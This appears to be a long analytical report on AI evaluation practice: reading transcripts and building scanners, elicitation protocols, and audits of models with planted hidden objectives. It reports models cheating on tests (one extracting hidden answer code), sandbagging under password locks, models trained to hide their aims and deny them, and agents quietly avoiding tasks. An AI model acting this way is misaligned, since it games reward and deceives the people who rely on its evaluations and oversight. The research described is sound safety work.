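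After finishing their own analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that researchers at Amazon had already reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, rejecting 20 and accepting 21. If each team had rejected about half the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25, so they were clearly detecting something real. They still disagreed about nine tasks, even though the benchmark was small and had a written policy, so one might expect the right answers to be fairly plain.

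### One model, three time horizons

The conflicting time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from an evaluation METR (2026) published in June. METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It runs the model on software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, fits a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of the time people take, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

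METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such runs. Suppose a model makes ten runs at tasks of about 16 hours. Three succeed without cheating, three fail without cheating and four succeed by cheating. The table shows the success rate under each way of scoring the cheating runs, beside METR's actual estimates.

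| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate in the invented runs | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10 | over 270 hours | none reported |

In the invented case, 16 hours is beyond the model's horizon, at it or well within it, depending on how the runs are treated, although nobody disputes what happened in any of them. METR's real estimates differ so widely partly because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

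Scoring cheating as failure gives the model no credit for work it didn't do, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for the ability it took to find the loophole, but the work the task was meant to represent probably has no such loophole. Discarding the runs counts them neither way, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar ones where it didn't, which is doubtful if it tends to cheat when it is stuck.

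Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, by METR's usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, although the reasoning would fail for a model that really did depart from the trend.

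The transcripts show that the model cheated, but not what it would have done if the loophole had been closed, so a more skilful reader could not have settled the matter. To find out, METR would have had to repair the tasks and run them again. It could also have tried different instructions, since it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. On the centre's CheatBench, the probability of cheating ranges from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok.

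The time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve used to estimate it, so an evaluator who scored every run correctly could still get a misleading horizon from the wrong curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, and difficulty rose more regularly outside that range.

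### From open reading to an automatic scanner

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step written procedure for log analysis. Several of the evaluators who had independently learned these lessons worked on it, including staff of AISI, METR and CAISI. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says the centre contributed practices from its own review. The procedure leads from a general question, through open reading, to a scanner, an automatic method for finding some pattern in transcripts. At each step, only some of the work can be done by following instructions.

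| Step | What a newcomer could follow | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Write down the question and how the test ran | What the test was meant to measure |
| Prepare the logs | Standardise formats and remove incomplete runs | Whether the missing runs matter |
| Explore | Sample passes, failures, and long and short runs | What looks odd |
| Refine the question | Turn a suspicion into signs that a scanner could detect | Which suspicions to pursue |
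| Develop the scanner | Define categories, give examples, demand cited passages | Where one category ends and the next begins |
| Validate it | Compare its labels with human ones | Who labels, and how many transcripts are enough |
| Use the results | Report rates instead of anecdotes | Whether to repair, rerun or exclude |

The exploration step comes with plenty of advice, such as to look at runs that almost reached a limit, and to read some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. This is good advice for choosing transcripts, but it doesn't cover what to notice in them, and a fault that nobody notices at this stage never gets a scanner of its own.

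Dubois and colleagues illustrate the later steps with a scanner for refusals. After the keyword search failed, they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: the agent tried earnestly, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. They tested the scanner on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. It chose the right category 99 per cent of the time. In detecting whether the agent had refused, it scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found.

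In these results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They decided to count this as refusal and rewrote the definition of the third category to include it. The near-perfect score had therefore measured how well the scanner matched their earlier idea of a refusal. They had to read the transcripts and reconsider what to count to see that this idea was too narrow, which better scanning would not have revealed. The new definition isn't obviously right either, because an agent that calls a task unsolvable may be mistaken, in which case the failure reflects its ability.

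The tau-bench study contains a rough test of how much a written procedure conveys. Kirgis and colleagues gave two language models a five-step rubric for recognising flawed tasks, with instructions to check the airline's policy first, then the customer's request, then the answer on file. With this rubric, the models found nearly all the flawed tasks but were much worse at recognising sound ones. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers had judged flawed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet flagged 9.

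Some of those false alarms may have been correct. Sonnet flagged all 24 tasks on the Amazon team's list, including four that Kirgis and colleagues had passed. It agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of the 50 tasks, exactly as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. On this evidence, a good model with a good rubric may be about as reliable as a second group of experts, at least for the kinds of faults already in the rubric. The rubric came from people who had read many transcripts.

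### What 293 flags are worth

A scanner that does very well in validation can still produce mostly false alarms, because artifacts are often rare. Suppose cheating has tainted 1 per cent of an evaluator's 10,000 transcripts. Her scanner flags 95 per cent of the tainted transcripts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98 per cent of the clean ones (its specificity). It would flag 95 tainted transcripts and 198 clean ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

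- Of the 100 tainted transcripts, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 clean transcripts, it wrongly flags 2 per cent, or 198.
- It flags 293 in all, and 95 of those, or 32 per cent, are really tainted.

She can't simply discard every flagged run, because she would lose two good results for each bad one, and ignoring the flags would leave 100 false results in her data. So somebody has to read the 293. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 73 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole set, though the flagged transcripts are the hardest to judge. Scanning is fairly cheap by comparison. In 2025 AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, which would come to roughly £3,300 for 10,000.

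The share of flags that are real depends on how common the problem is. If 0.1 per cent of the transcripts were tainted, about 4.5 per cent of flags would be real, compared with 84 per cent if 10 per cent were tainted. An evaluator who has learned to trust her scanner on a model that often cheats may therefore be badly misled when she uses it on one that rarely does.

A second scanner could shorten the reading. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 293 transcripts would leave about 94 flagged, 90 of them correctly, but would miss 5 more tainted ones. But language models probably don't make independent mistakes. Of the 25 tau-bench tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, GPT-5 and Sonnet flagged at least 6 of the same ones, when independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 4. These are small numbers, but two models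 that read the same ambiguous passage may well misread it in the same way.

The evaluator can't easily check the sensitivity she has assumed. If it is right, only 5 of the 9,707 transcripts that the scanner passed are tainted, and she has an 85 per cent chance of finding none of them in a random sample of 300. If the scanner instead catches only half of the tainted transcripts, it has missed 50, and she still has about a 21 per cent chance of finding none. As in red-teaming, the reader sees false alarms and can correct them, but doesn't see the misses. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, and they list the right size for a validation set as an open question.

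### Turning each artifact into a rule

One reply is that readers of transcripts need special judgment only once per artifact, because after someone notices a fault, they can write a rule against it or repair the task. CAISI's review supports this. Its new instructions for CVE-Bench tell models that they may inspect source code and that a run will fail unless it uses the specified weakness. CAISI now also runs its coding tests without internet access. The clearer instructions made cheating less likely and reduced reviewers' false alarms, which made cheating easier to recognise.

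Much of what experienced readers know could be written down but hasn't been. Kirgis and colleagues complain that findings about faulty benchmarks are scattered across blog posts, papers and social media, and they propose a public register of the known problems with each benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. A sentence in the benchmark's documentation would have been enough. In Collins's terms this is relational tacit knowledge, and a register would be an easy way to make it explicit.

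Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built benchmark would need no log analysis, but argue that people will still have to read transcripts because, as tasks grow longer, even rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut. CAISI's data give this argument some support. Cybench's solutions were online for every model that had internet access, but CAISI found only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and capable models, using them to pass. Rules based on the earlier models' transcripts could have seemed complete until those two were tested.

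METR's experience is stronger evidence. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of its task suite, and most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy loopholes. METR had fixed the artifacts it knew about, as the reply recommends. Five months later, a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still cheated through enough loopholes in the revised suite to make its result unusable. The repairs may have prevented something worse, but nobody has run the model on the old suite to find out.

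General rules last longer than specific ones. A ban on internet access, for example, stops a model from looking up answers online, even by routes no evaluator has thought of, but it also removes legitimate help. CAISI saw models consult software manuals and, in code-breaking challenges, a public database of factorised numbers, much as a human attacker might. For hacking tests it therefore settled on allowing software installation and access to a list of approved sites. Other evaluators can copy that list, but it rests on a judgment about which uses are realistic, and that judgment will need revising as models and tasks change.

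Models might eventually write such rules themselves, though the evidence so far from a related task is discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But designing a test is harder than spotting a fault in one, and CAISI's "other" category already lets a reviewing model report something that no rule describes.

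Examiners could also use the growing stock of confirmed artifacts to test candidates. They could give candidates old transcripts, some with faults that several teams have confirmed, and count both the faults they miss and the sound results they reject. Cases like the nine disputed tau-bench tasks would need to be marked differently, perhaps on the reasons a candidate gives. Examiners would also want to include some kinds of fault that have never appeared in a published rubric, since a candidate who had memorised the rubrics could find all the others.

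## Three written protocols for elicitation

Reading transcripts is only part of an elicitor's work, and three public bodies have tried to write down more of it. AISI's Science of Evaluations team published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. In January 2026 NIST issued AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* document in July 2026.

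| | AI Security Institute | NIST | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Checklist, with a public summary | Initial public draft, voluntary | Finished guidance |
| Intended readers | Its own researchers | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Third-party evaluators, including new ones |
| Covers agents | Yes | Yes | No |

The three documents are not fully independent. The British and American institutes both belong to the Network, whose document builds on NIST's draft and refers readers to AISI's protocol for details. When all three agree on a practice, it means that a small group of institutes has settled on it, which is weaker support than if three groups had arrived at it separately.

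NIST also appears not to have issued a final version of its draft since the comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were emerging, so the draft is not a record of settled method. Some of the replies asked for a wider scope. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from researchers at Princeton, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that evaluators should measure how reliably a model performs. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations that support certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly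 rely on the results. This certification would apply to AI systems and would not settle who is fit to test them.

### What became a rule

AISI's team spent two months standardising how the institute's groups ran elicitation experiments. Under its checklist, researchers must establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. The baseline is the score before any elicitation, and researchers need it to work out what the elicitor's work added. They must also keep test data out of tuning and consider whether the tasks they tune on resemble the ones they report on.

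They report failed ideas as well as successful ones, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI's rule deals with the kind of relational tacit knowledge that the red-teamers in Inie and colleagues' study were willing to share but seldom recorded.

NIST's draft follows the order of an evaluation, from defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, through running tests, to analysing and reporting results. It calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The Network takes three principles for test design from the draft. Results should be comparable across models, the test should resemble real use as far as possible, and thoroughness should be weighed against cost.

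The Network's rules are the most specific about settings and records. An evaluator should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and its effect on the score. She should also name the company that served the model, because two providers may run the same model with different input limits, or with its numbers stored less precisely to save memory. She should run each item several times, since a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. She should start with small runs to catch bugs before spending much on computing.

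Most of these rules are general scientific practice and not specific to language models. Psychologists and drug researchers also use baselines, pilot studies and careful records, and a competent scientist from another field could follow most of the list on her first day. This helps explain why the institutes could write the rules down so quickly. The rules still matter, because many published papers omit even the date of the test.

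In its glossary, the Network calls preregistration best practice and defines it as agreeing on the experiments, and even drafting the report, before anyone starts work with the model. The body of the document doesn't explain how to do this for elicitation, where the evaluator can't know which fixes she will want to try until she has read the transcripts. She could still commit in advance to a budget, a final test set and a stopping rule, which would make it harder to stop as soon as she got a convenient score.

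*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, goes further by covering effort and time. Evaluators would report how they identified or controlled differences in both, as well as how they separated their pilot, tuning and final data. Two scores that look comparable may come from two days' work and two months' work, and a log of settings alone wouldn't necessarily show the difference.

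### The price of holding data back

The Network regards tuning on the same data used for the reported results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It risks overfitting, where a new prompt improves the score on those items more than on similar ones.

On a test of 100 items, an evaluator who followed the Network's recommended split might explore with 5, tune on 75 and report on 20. Suppose that the model solves 10 of the last 20. Treating those items as a random sample of similar tasks, the 95 per cent interval extends either side of her score by

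1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. A developer that had promised extra security for any model scoring above 40 per cent would learn very little from this, because the model's real success rate could plausibly be 30 or 70 per cent.

| Items in the reported score | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% |
| 60 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |

Someone who broke the rule and reported on all 100 items would get an interval less than half as wide, but the score would probably be too high. How much too high depends on how hard she had searched. If she tried ten equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, their scores on the 75 tuning items would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 9 points.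 But they wouldn't be independent, because all ten prompts are tested on the same items. If those shared items accounted for three quarters of the variation, the best score would on average be only about 4 points too high.

The 20-item score has a standard error of 11 points, so a score obtained by following the rule could easily be further from the truth than one obtained by breaking it. An evaluator of dangerous abilities might even prefer the overfitted score, because overfitting tends to overstate an ability, which is the safer error.

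The rule is still a good one, because readers can see the width of an interval but not how much overfitting has raised a score. The exaggeration could also be far larger than in this example, since an elicitor who reads her failures closely may write hints into the prompt that nearly give away the answers to those items. She could report the tuning score beside the final one, so that readers can see whether the score fell suspiciously far.

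Repeating the same items adds less precision than testing new ones. If every item were a coin toss for the model, five runs of each would narrow the interval from 22 points to 10. But if the model always solved 10 of the items and always failed the other 10, the repeats would add no information about how it would do on new tasks. Real tests fall between these two cases, so an evaluator who counted her 100 runs as 100 separate items would claim too much precision.

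The recommended percentages are only a rule of thumb. The Network notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters, so an evaluator with a very large test needn't use three quarters of it for tuning. With only 100 items, she has to trade precision in tuning against precision in the reported score. Tuning on 35 and reporting on 60 would cut the margin of error to 13 points, but a single item would then move the tuning score by almost 3 points, and she could easily mistake luck for a better prompt. No general formula can determine the best split, because it depends on how much improvement she expects to find.

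A longer test would narrow the margin. She would need about 480 items for a fifth of them to give a margin of 10 points. Some benchmarks are long enough, such as DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. It has 600 questions, and a fifth of those would give a margin of about 9 points. It is harder to build that many difficult tasks for agents, because each may take days. The invented evaluator who tried to break into a network in nine reserved tasks and succeeded in five would have a margin of roughly 32 points.

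FedScoop quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, on the importance of a test that the models have never seen. This precaution differs from the Network's split. Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, but an evaluator with access to the whole test can still overfit her prompts to it.

### What the rules leave to judgment

The checklist's section on "elicitation craftsmanship" is less precise than its section on experimental design. It covers detecting and fixing "egregious failures", making sure the model has appropriate tools, and exhausting the prompt techniques that could improve its performance. An experienced elicitor probably knows what AISI means by these items, but a beginner could mark the last one complete after trying only the techniques she knew.

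AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and treats the "more intuitive or creative aspects" as evolving norms that a working group coordinates and a growing community of practice shapes. This could mean that the craft can't be put into words, though AISI doesn't claim that. It could also mean that its researchers haven't yet agreed on the best method, or that they expect the method to change with the next model. The last explanation best fits AISI's complaint that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

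AISI offers no experiment that measures how much of elicitation is craft, and that part may shrink with time. In 2026 AISI released an Engineering Playbook, which it described as a complete resource on the methods and practices it had developed while evaluating frontier models, along with parts of its software. Whether or not it is complete, the release shows that a year after the protocol AISI had found more to write down or build into tools.

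The elicitor also has to decide which attacker to imitate. AISI notes that attackers differ in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. An elicitor who uses every technique she knows estimates what the most capable attacker could get from the model. To estimate what a teenager with a chatbot subscription could get, she has to leave out tricks she uses without thinking, and she may not notice all of them. The Moscow physicists likewise failed to mention their short threads because they took them for granted. A written list of techniques helps because she can go through it and ask which ones the imagined attacker would know.

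The Network says that much depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. She should always score different models' answers in the same way, but she may have reason to vary how she obtains them, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do. ARC Prize dealt with this by publishing scores from both of its harnesses, though an evaluator with a smaller budget may have to pick one.

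The Network also gives no test for when to stop tuning. Evaluators should use the final data only after tuning is complete, but they have to decide for themselves when that is. Even METR's stopping rule leaves part of that decision to them.

The Network relies instead on records. If an evaluator lists every setting she tried and discarded, others can check whether her final setup was a fair test, though this still takes judgment. Suppose her records show 30 changes, of which 28 reword the prompt and none affects how the scaffold handles old messages. An experienced reader would notice the gap at once, but someone who had never seen a model lose track of a long task might be impressed by the number of changes.

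### Exclusions for scope

The Network's document doesn't cover red-team testing, evaluations of agents, expert capability assessment, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people, the construction of new tests, or the interpretation of results. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats these exclusions prominently. This is helpful because a client who hears that an evaluator follows international best practice might assume that it covers everything.

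Several of these parts of the craft can clearly be written down. The Network refers readers who want to test agents to NIST's draft, METR's protocol and two research papers. It also says that many of its own practices apply to agents. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to turn to agents next. They began with automated tests because new third-party evaluators are likely to run those first.

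Studies of human uplift (how much a model improves what a person can do) are a similar case. The Network points to existing suggestions from RAND, and four months later NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on the subject ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Interpretation is harder to classify. NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, so at least some of the work can be described, but instructions for calculating an interval don't settle what a government should do about a score of 50 per cent.

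The document explains its other exclusions less fully. It names no outside guidance for red-team testing, though it notes that testers can automate some of it, such as checking whether a model refuses. It says expert capability assessment needs specialists in the relevant field. That may make general guidance difficult to write, but it could also lead a committee of measurement experts to leave the job to others, and we can't tell which reason applied from the exclusion alone.

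To show that a task resists codification, someone has to write instructions, train people to use them and find that they still can't do the task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports such an attempt, although for grading rather than elicitation. Mental-health experts rated AI systems' answers to users after a 90-minute session on the task and the meaning of the points on the scale. Their ratings were still too inconsistent for consequential decisions. On professional boundaries, one expert gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2, while another spread her ratings across 3, 4 and 5.

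The study attributes this to different clinical philosophies, not to confusion about the rubric. One expert remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". If this explanation is right, longer training wouldn't have made the experts agree unless some of them had given up their views. But their knowledge wasn't necessarily tacit, since each might have been able to say quite clearly what she thought a good answer was. An institute could get consistent grades by writing a rubric that adopted one philosophy, but this would hide a real disagreement. The study presents its result as an existence proof from one panel and calls for replication.

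This difficulty is smaller in hacking tests, because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. An elicitor working on medical advice or persuasion may face it along with all the other difficulties. She can't tell whether a new prompt has improved the model until the graders agree on what counts as an improvement.

### A newcomer with only the documents

With the three documents, a careful software engineer who had never evaluated a model could state what she wanted to measure, pick a public benchmark, and run it with Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which comes with many benchmarks installed. She would divide her data properly, keep full logs, and report an interval along with her score. A second team could repeat her work. On a multiple-choice test of scientific knowledge, her result might well be as good as an expert's.

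The Network gives evaluators one way to discover their own mistakes. It advises them to compare their results on the exploratory items with scores from the developer or other published evaluations, which serve as a rough ground truth, and to investigate large differences.

With so few items, this check will reliably catch only large faults. Suppose the developer reports 80 per cent and a faulty server has lowered the model's score to 60 per cent. If the newcomer investigates whenever the model solves two or fewer of her 5 exploratory items, she will catch the fault about 32 per cent of the time and investigate about 6 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. If she waits until she has 50 tuning items and investigates at 35 or fewer, she will catch it about 95 per cent of the time with the same rate of false alarms. The advice is sound, but she should repeat the check once she has more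 data.

A newcomer can use published scores to find out that she is doing worse than other people at elicitation, but not that everyone has missed something. Before OpenAI looked into its model's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a newcomer who reproduced the published score would have concluded that her setup was fine. And a private test of dangerous abilities on a new model may have no published score.

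She would also have to decide what to do first. A small organisation can't follow every recommendation, and the Network lists which ones to prioritise as an open question. According to AISI's summary, the French institute INESIA has since proposed that an evaluator begin with the decision her work will inform, ask which results would change it, and run light tests before deciding whether to go deeper. This is sensible advice for an experienced evaluator, but a newcomer who saw nothing in a light test might stop there, not realising that a better scaffold would have shown her something.

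Some of what a newcomer needs will be deliberately kept out of public documents. Canada's AI safety institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), that evaluators should be as open as possible and let others replicate their work where feasible. But it makes an exception for sensitive material, including what evaluators learn from jailbreaks. The exception is reasonable, since an attacker could use the same material. However, a newcomer outside the institutes can't judge from public guidance how much of the craft remains unwritten, because some of it may be in documents she isn't allowed to see.

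The newcomer also lacks colleagues to consult. AISI can leave the intuitive parts of elicitation to a community of practice because its researchers belong to one, and a researcher who is unsure whether a failure is egregious can ask a colleague. The Network's guidance is for outside organisations, and the new ones among them are the least likely to have anyone to ask.

### Whether users get better results

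None of the three bodies appears to have published a comparison of how elicitors perform with and without its document. AISI introduced its protocol to make experiments more reproducible, comparable and easier to analyse, but its summary gives no before-and-after figures. NIST asked readers how useful its practices were, which would produce opinions rather than measurements. The strongest evidence that written instructions can convey this kind of skill comes from a related task, in which language models given a five-step rubric found nearly all the faulty items in a benchmark.

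There is good reason to expect some benefit from the protocols. Evaluators who keep their tuning data separate will avoid a known statistical error, whether or not anyone has measured how often they used to make it. Those who record the provider and the reasoning setting will be able to explain some otherwise puzzling differences between scores. There is much less reason to expect a benefit from the advice on craftsmanship, because telling evaluators to exhaust the techniques might change nothing if they already thought they had.

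An institute could test consistency by giving the documents to half of a group of new evaluators and comparing how much the scores varied within each half. If five evaluators who followed the same checklist all scored the model at about 50 per cent, they might have measured its ability accurately, or the checklist might have led all five to overlook the same missing tool. Testing a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the organisers already know, would help to distinguish these cases.

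## Audits of models with a planted objective, by people and by AI agents

Researchers have tested auditors on models in which they had planted hidden faults, mostly aims and habits rather than abilities. An alignment audit is a search for aims or habits that a model's developer did not intend. If researchers have trained such an aim into the model themselves, they can tell for certain whether an auditor has found it.

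Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. Anthropic trains its chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that learns to imitate human judgments and scores the chatbot's replies. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the five it had not been trained to exploit. Nothing linked the 52 habits except their supposed effect on the score, so the organisers concluded that they had planted a general aim, to do whatever reward models rate highly. They also trained the model never to admit this aim.

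Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how the organisers had trained it. Only three of the teams could study a sample of its training data. The teams chatted with the model, listed its odd replies and asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). After a period of free investigation, each team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits that had the same cause.

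Of the four teams, only the three with the data succeeded. Each of the three found the small set of documents that had taught the model about reward models' errors, and could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or questioning the model. One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, looked at which features became active, and traced one of them back to the documents.

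### Skill or access

This game is better evidence about access than about skill. All three teams with the data won, so any differences in skill between them did not change the result. The score alone is weak evidence that access mattered, because if one team had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would have been the team without the data. The stronger evidence is that every winning team found the answer through documents that the losing team could not see.

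Anthropic later found that the best team's tool was not essential, because an ordinary search that ranks documents by similarity of meaning found the crucial documents equally well when given the same sentence. A newcomer with the data might therefore have won if she had thought to search for text about AI misbehaviour. Somebody had to think of that, but the idea can be stated in one sentence, and the teams already knew that something was wrong with the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, partly because a real fault may not trace back to a small set of documents.

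In another game, skilled auditors failed despite having plenty of time. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of which had been password-locked by their trainers to underperform on tests. The other three were sound but had odd, harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly, whereas calling every model sound would have got three right. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly judged all three sound ones to be underperforming.

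The auditors then received 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, which weeks of reading transcripts and rewording prompts had not done. But training sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The auditors' final score was two out of five. More access helped them find hidden ability, but they interpreted their findings badly. It isn't clear that better auditors would have won. Taylor and colleagues tried further methods after the game, when they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that any would have changed the result.

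Being allowed to train the model may in future further reduce how much auditors have to search for hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method still needs to be compared with others. Where it works, the auditor needs much less skill at finding the right prompt.

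### How AI agents did

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again as often as the organisers like, and they can change its tools while keeping its skill the same. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the reward-model game with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting the model's features. It found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of runs. The search and inspection tools were the key to winning, which supports the view that access decided the outcome of the human game.

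The agent's main weakness was that it stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another program pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. This is a large gain, but smaller than one might expect. If each run had an independent 13 per cent chance of success and the right answer were always recognised, ten runs would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, and four would be enough to reach roughly 42 per cent. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling program sometimes failed to pick out a correct answer from the wrong ones.

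The human teams' three wins out of three, against the agent's 42 per cent, are only modest evidence that people were better, because three teams with a 42 per cent chance each would all win about 7 per cent of the time. Anthropic also tuned the agent on the same game it used to test it, which may have raised the agent's score.

Of two other agents, one wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The tasks differ in difficulty, but it makes sense that an agent did best when told what to look for. According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay about the same research, almost all of the work in an audit goes into forming the right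 hypothesis, and checking it is relatively easy.

A single game can't show which faults agents tend to miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained each model on documents describing its behaviour or conversations displaying it, then trained it not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

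| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with software that wrote many varied prompts for it | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

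The scoring is generous, since a developer given ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have a lot of work to do to find the right one. AuditBench also contains no sound models, so an agent is not penalised for being suspicious of everything. The human auditors lost the sandbagging game by being too suspicious in this way.

The agent's success rate on AuditBench varied widely between groups of models. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. No tool raised the agent's score on the hardest group by more than about 2 points, and most lowered it. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that hides its aims, so a good average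 on AuditBench offers little reassurance.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why useful tools often failed to help agents. Agents frequently ignored them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the agent never used it. Some tools produced distracting results, such as confessions to faults the model didn't have. Agents also sometimes misread the evidence they had. One model grew steadily more excitable during a conversation, and agents took this for flattery even though the summaries described it directly. A human apprentice might make all of these mistakes. More capable agents may make fewer of them, and the researchers expect that the need for supporting software may shrink.

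### People and scripts on the same challenges

A red-teamer can also automate probing without an agent, by writing a script that sends a model hundreds of variations on an idea. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared people who did this with people who typed their own prompts. Their data came from Crucible, a free website where users try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges.

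Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for users who worked entirely by hand. Only 347 cases, about 5 per cent of the total, involved automation. In 187 of these the user also did some work by hand, and the success rate was 63.1 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for the purely automated cases.

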